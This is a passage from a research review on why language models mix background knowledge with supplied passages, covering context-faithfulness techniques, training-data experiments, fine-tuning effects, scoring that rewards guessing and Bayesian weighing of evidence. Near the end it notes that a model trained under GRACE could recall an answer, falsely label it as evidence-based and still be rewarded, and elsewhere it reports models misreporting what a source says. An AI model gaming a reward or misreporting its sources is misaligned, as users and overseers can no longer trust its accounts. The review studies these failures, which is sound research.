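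The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on Natural Questions. With the original and altered passages, the score is the percentage of answers that match the passage. With irrelevant passages, it is the percentage that match the closed-book answer.

| Technique | Original passage | Altered passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 65.0 | 31.0 |
| Better prompt | 75.8 | 66.7 | 29.1 |
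| Further training | 59.6 | 52.7 | 48.1 |
| Separate checks for relevance and faithfulness | 66.1 | 52.2 | 73.3 |
| PH3, favouring context | 75.3 | 64.4 | 26.9 |
| PH3, favouring memory | 76.4 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
| COIECD | 76.2 | 60.1 | 40.8 |
| ACD | 76.3 | 62.1 | 44.6 |

Every technique that clearly improved the score on irrelevant passages lowered it on altered ones, and no technique did well on both across all the models. Hagström and colleagues suggest choosing a technique based on the passages a system is likely to retrieve. The scores for irrelevant passages should be treated with some caution, because a model scores well by keeping the answer it gave without a passage, even if that answer is wrong. About 14% of the supposedly irrelevant passages may also have contained the correct answer.

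The techniques looked much more effective on CounterFact's short, artificial sentences. Using PH3 to favour context raised the same Qwen model's score on altered sentences from 26% to 84%. A better prompt raised it to 99%, probably because the default prompt contained no instructions. Neither technique made much difference on the altered Natural Questions passages. A head that strongly affects answers to one-sentence prompts may therefore matter little when a model reads real paragraphs.

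### From small open models to frontier models

Removing or altering parts of a network requires access to its internals, so outside researchers can do this only with open models. The experiments on heads and feed-forward layers described here used models with at most 12 billion parameters. Context-aware decoding needs logits, so it can't run on services that don't provide them.

Outsiders can only compare the answers of closed models. Tao and Agrawal found that misleading passages made GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 get some questions wrong that they had answered correctly without a passage. The open models made the same kind of error, but that doesn't show that the same parts of the network caused it in both.

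Open models also vary considerably. In Fouilhé and colleagues' tests, larger models tended to give more remembered answers, partly because small ones often didn't know the fact. Most models also relied more on memory for countries that people write about often, but this pattern disappeared in Qwen3 14B and 32B. Post-training had no consistent effect. On questions about capitals, the Instruct versions of Ministral 3 gave remembered answers 41 percentage points more often than the base models, while the Reasoning versions gave them 14 points less often.

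A model's behavior can also change greatly with the wording of the prompt. Replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" could change the share of remembered answers by up to 95 percentage points, according to the paper's results, though its abstract gives 80. In Pythia 2.8B, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question raised the share of answers that followed the sentence from 29% to 93%. In some Ministral models, similar filler lowered that share by up to 39 percentage points. Findings about attention heads from a study that uses only one prompt format may therefore apply only to that format.

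Frontier models also often reason in writing before they answer, which can change how much they rely on stored knowledge versus context. In Ministral 3 8B, written reasoning reduced remembered answers from 32% to 3% for named subjects, but in Gemma 3 12B it raised them from 4% to 15%. The companies that build frontier models have the access needed to block attention from a named subject to a false sentence, as Paraselli and colleagues did, and check whether the remembered answer returns. Repeating the test after the model has written its reasoning would show whether the same mechanism still operates.

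## Why training leads models to mix background knowledge with context

Training, rather than deliberate design, produced attention heads that handle both memory and context, because they helped a model predict text or earn rewards. Researchers have offered several reasons why training would also lead a model to mix the two sources, and each explains different failures.

### Text that mostly agrees with the world

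Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to raise the probability it gives to each actual next token in ordinary text. If an article names Warsaw as Poland's capital and later mentions the capital again, the model can predict "Warsaw" by copying it from the earlier sentence or by recalling it from background knowledge. Most text is accurate on such points, so the two sources usually agree, and training does little to make the model keep them separate.

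If this is right, a model should be able to separate background knowledge from context when its training requires it. The model trained for *DisentQA* learned to give one answer from the passage and another from memory once its training included altered passages. But the argument doesn't predict which source a model will follow when the two disagree.

In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 50,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and subject of study. They then put an altered biography in the context and recorded whether the model gave the altered value or the one it had learned.

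When each training document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to read them from the context. When each document instead contained two paraphrased paragraphs about each of three people, in random order, the model learned to read from the context first and to recall later. If a biography in the context contradicted a learned fact, this model consistently gave the biography's altered value, even though it gave the learned value a probability of 0.998 when there was no biography. So when the context and the learned facts always agreed in training, the model relied heavily on the context rather than mixing the two.

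The model began to rely on memory over conflicting context when the researchers changed 1% of the values in the first paragraph about each person and left the later paragraph correct. Copying from the first paragraph then gave the right value 99% of the time, so memory became the better predictor once recall was more accurate than that.

This change had a cost, because the model also got worse at reading about people it had never encountered. It got much less worse if a few people appeared very often in training and most appeared rarely, since the rare ones still required reading. The table gives the final accuracy on unfamiliar people, in percent:

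| Values changed in training | Everyone equally common | A few people very common |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5 | 84.0 |
| 5% | 16.8 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 14.1 | 57.4 |

When 1% of values were changed and some people appeared much more often than others, the model relied on memory for the people it saw most often and on context for those it saw least. Real models show a similar pattern with famous and obscure facts. Kim and colleagues conclude that this pattern requires repetition, some inconsistency and a skewed distribution together.

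Even in this artificial setting, the models didn't learn to recall facts reliably when there were 100,000 people instead of 50,000, or when the skew was much steeper. The later paragraph was also always correct, so ignoring a false statement always helped the models predict it. In real text, ignoring a false statement often doesn't help. If Bonn is the capital of Germany in chapter one of a novel, a model that predicts "Berlin" in chapter two will usually be wrong.

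Pretraining teaches a model whether context or background knowledge better predicts the next word in a given kind of text, but it rarely requires the model to state separately what the text claims and what is true. Fact-checks and some book reviews contain both, but they are probably a small share of the training data. Something similar may happen in other kinds of training, since *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) found that after long training, networks ended up with a hybrid of learning from context and relying on their weights.

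### Fine-tuning examples that repeat what the model knows

After pretraining, developers usually fine-tune a model on instructions paired with good responses. Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) found in *Context-Parametric Inversion* that this fine-tuning makes models follow their context more at first and then less, even though many of the instructions come with a text. They fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters each on three common instruction datasets, and during training they tested the models on cases where the context contradicted what the model had memorized. On one dataset, Llama 2 7B's context-following rate rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to about 35%. Its scores on standard benchmarks kept improving long after the fall began.

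Their explanation concerns examples that a model can answer without reading the context. Suppose one training passage reports that Emmy loved playing the violin, and another reports that Einstein did. The question is which instrument the person played. Before fine-tuning, the model might give "violin" a probability of 0.05 for Emmy, whom it has never heard of, and 0.60 for Einstein. The losses are

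−ln 0.05 ≈ 3.0 for Emmy and −ln 0.60 ≈ 0.5 for Einstein

The Emmy example has a larger loss and so more influence on the weights, so the model first learns to read the context. Once it does this well, the loss on that example is close to zero. Recalling that Einstein played the violin can still slightly lower the loss on the Einstein example, and no example penalises recall, so the model starts to rely more on memory again. Goyal and colleagues prove that this can happen over two training steps in a one-layer model, which is much simpler than a real language model.

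Their experiments are more convincing than the proof. To check whether the model was memorising relevant facts during fine-tuning, they first removed every example that mentioned a country or its capital. The context-following rate on questions about capitals still fell. It also fell when they kept only examples that came with a context, and when they trained on SQuAD, a reading test whose passages contain the answers word for word. But it barely fell when they removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model could best predict without the context. Removing these examples also left a smaller and harder training set, which might explain part of the improvement.

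Adding passages with swapped names helped less. When the added data was 10% the size of the original set, the model followed altered biographies more often, but it was no better at ending a famous quotation with an unusual word when asked to. Its SQuAD score dropped from 76% to 62%.

Kim and colleagues' results seem to contradict the main finding, but they compared models only at the start and end of fine-tuning, so they would have missed a higher peak in between. They fine-tuned Pythia 6.9B on Tulu, one of the datasets Goyal used with the same model. To test it, they stated false capitals in the context and then asked what the capitals were. The share of answers that followed the context rose from 5% to 78%, and for OLMo 7B it rose from 39% to 72%. Even in Goyal's results, Llama 2 followed the context slightly more often after fine-tuning than before. Redundant examples may therefore explain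 why models lose some of the gain during fine-tuning, but they can't explain why models mix the sources before fine-tuning.

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) instead links the loss to the chat template, the markers that show which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the model. Instructions that depend on a supplied text were rare in the three datasets the paper examined, so a model may learn to give the user's words too little weight. Marking those instructions during training improved performance on reading tasks.

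The rarity of examples with a context can't fully explain Goyal's results, because the decline continued when every example had a context. But Goyal's tests used each dataset's template, so the template could also have contributed. Running the same conflict questions with and without the template, at several points in fine-tuning, would show how much it contributed.

### False statements that appear together

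A web page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to claim that the Earth is flat. If false statements cluster in this way, a model can predict text better by estimating whether the current page is reliable. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that this could produce truth directions. It could also cause mixing, because a false statement in the context would make the model less likely to use true facts from memory.

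They built the idea into artificial sequences of the form x, y, x′, y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are their attributes, such as "France", "Paris", "Churchill", "British". With probability ρ both attributes are correct, and otherwise both are random. A model that has memorised the facts can check y and use the result to predict y′. If there are very many possible attributes, the average saving in bits is

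H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The uncertainty about whether a sequence is true is 1 bit when half the sequences are true, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even with 99% true sequences, a one-layer model learned to distinguish true sequences from false ones. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training batches, and a clear separation between the two kinds of sequence appeared after about 7,500. At the same time, the model began to give the correct second attribute a lower probability after a false first one. When every training sequence was true, the separation did not appear.

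Llama 3 8B behaved similarly when Ravfogel and colleagues asked it to complete sentences about the languages people speak. After two false sentences about other people, the correct language was about 4.6 times less probable than after two true ones. Shifting the model's activations from "false" towards "true" tended to raise the probability again.

A model could also produce this result without having learned anything about unreliable web pages. After two examples that pair a person with the wrong language, it may simply continue the pattern. Putting false sentences about chemistry before a question about languages would be a better test.

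The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker still. It comes from 2,913 news articles in which annotators labelled events as certainly true or certainly false. Two events from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict. But in this kind of labelling, a "false" event is usually one the article reports as not having happened. An accurate report that nobody died and police made no arrests would therefore contain two "false" events. The hypothesis is plausible for conspiracy websites, but these figures do little to support it.

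### Scoring that rewards guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that most benchmarks give developers an incentive to build models that guess, because a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini scored slightly higher than GPT-5 mini because it answered nearly everything, although more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. When a document lacks a detail, a model shaped by such scoring may fill the gap from memory.

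To illustrate the problem, Kalai and colleagues had models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Judging by the reported scores, this cut Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28% to 9%. It also cut correct answers from 71% to 61%, so a leaderboard based on accuracy would rank the more cautious version lower.

This shows what scoring rewards, but not what happens when a model trains on those rewards. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, tested that with Qwen3 4B and questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong answer earned −1, and "I don't know" earned r, which varied between training runs. If p is the chance of being right, answering pays when

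p − (1 − p) > r, or equivalently p > (1 + r)/2

The table shows the results, with outcomes in percent:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Answering pays if p is above | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |

The questions had four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. The model therefore had no reason to abstain at the lowest reward for abstaining, and it never did. The test had only about 100 questions, but the trend is clear. The reward can also be too high. A smaller model, Granite 3.3 2B, abstained on every question when "I don't know" earned 0.3.

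These exam questions came without documents. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) came closer to testing missing context, using mathematics problems with a necessary condition removed or made vague. After ordinary training that rewarded correct answers, Llama 3.1 8B declined none of the unanswerable word problems in one test. When 10% of the training problems were unanswerable and training rewarded "I don't know" as the response to them, it declined 79%. It also declined 70% of unanswerable factual questions, up from 1%, although the added training examples were all mathematical. Its accuracy on ordinary school mathematics fell from 83% to 79%.

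Incentives affect whether a model fills a gap. They don't explain why a model would give a remembered answer instead of one stated in the passage, since giving either one counts as answering. They also aren't the only cause of gap-filling, because Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention fell during a training stage that used no rewards.

### Weighing a document against prior belief

Some mixing is simply good reasoning. The Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1932, and work on it began in 1923. Suppose a leaflet gives 1923 as the year it opened. A reader who was 99% sure of 1932, and gave the other 1% to 1923, should consider how likely the leaflet would be to print 1923 in each case. Say that is 95% if the bridge did open in 1923, and 2% if it opened in 1932 and the writer confused the dates. Then Bayes' rule gives

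P(1932 | leaflet) = (0.99 × 0.02) / (0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.95) ≈ 0.68

The reader should be less confident than before but still favour 1932. For an obscure bridge, the same reader might start with 60% for one year and 40% for the leaflet's year. The same calculation then leaves only about 3% for the first year, so the reader should accept the leaflet's date.

This account predicts that models will rely on firm memories and give up weak ones, and they often do. It also suggests that models shouldn't always follow their context. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) describes research that aims for "situated faithfulness", which means trusting the context when there is good reason to.

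But the calculation is about when the bridge opened. If the user asks which year the leaflet gives, the model can read 1923 directly from the text. Its belief about the bridge, however strong, is irrelevant unless the document is hard to read. If a scan is so smudged that the year could be 1923 or 1932, knowing when the bridge opened is good evidence of which year was printed. When the text is clear, doubt about the claim justifies a reply such as "The leaflet gives 1923, but I think the bridge opened in 1932," but not reporting that the leaflet gives 1932.

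Models also don't always weigh evidence sensibly when the question is about the world. A careful reader should accept a new name for a prime minister more readily than a new boiling point for water. But Augenstein reports that in her group's experiments, altered passages changed models' answers more for facts that never change than for facts that change often.

Part of this could come from the measurement, a variant of Du and colleagues' persuasion score. In the Ljubljana example, a move from 90% to 20% scored 1.36 nats. If the model had started at 50%, as it might for a fact with several past values, the same final distribution would have scored only 0.19 nats. Still, it should take strong evidence to move a good Bayesian reader from 90% to 20% on a fact that never changes. Mere repetition also influences GPT-4's answers, which is hard to defend as careful weighing of evidence.

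### Separating the explanations

These explanations can all be true at once, because they cover different failures.

| Explanation | What it covers best | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Training text rarely requires separate answers | Familiar facts that override a passage, and old answers to altered riddles | Why reliance on context rises and falls during fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuning examples repeat known facts | The return to memory late in fine-tuning | Mixing in models before fine-tuning |
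| False statements cluster | Worse recall after false sentences about something else | Filling in a missing detail |
| Scoring rewards guesses | Filling in a missing detail | Choosing memory over a clear passage |
| Models weigh evidence | Doubt about a weak source that contradicts a firm memory | Misreporting what a source states |

The Bayesian account is the easiest to test on existing models. An experimenter could give a model the bridge leaflet with a note that 1%, 20% or 50% of the dates in that series of leaflets are wrong, then ask in separate conversations which year the leaflet gives and when the bridge opened. If the model is weighing evidence, only its answer about the bridge should change with the error rate. If its answer about the leaflet changes too, it is mixing the sources in a way that Bayes' rule doesn't justify.

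A third version of the leaflet could omit the year and come with instructions that state the penalty for a wrong answer. If the model responds to incentives, a higher penalty should make it invent years less often. The penalty shouldn't affect how accurately the model reports a year printed in the leaflet.

To separate the other explanations, researchers would have to change the training data. They could start with Kim's invented biographies and train several models, changing one feature of the data for each. For one model, they would spread the false statements evenly across documents instead of clustering them. For another, they would use fine-tuning examples only about people who were absent from its earlier training data. They would train a third on questions about both what a biography states and what is true, with different answers whenever the biography is wrong.

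*GRACE* (2026) describes training that comes close to this. The training rewards a model for labelling an answer as based on the evidence when the retrieved text is sufficient, and as based on its own knowledge otherwise. But a model could recall an answer, label it as based on the evidence, and still be rewarded, because the reward depends on whether the text was sufficient and not on whether the model used it. Altered biographies would avoid this problem, because a recalled answer to a question about the text would be wrong. If the third model reported false biographies much more accurately than the other two, the main cause of misreporting would be that ordinary training seldom requires models to give the two answers separately.
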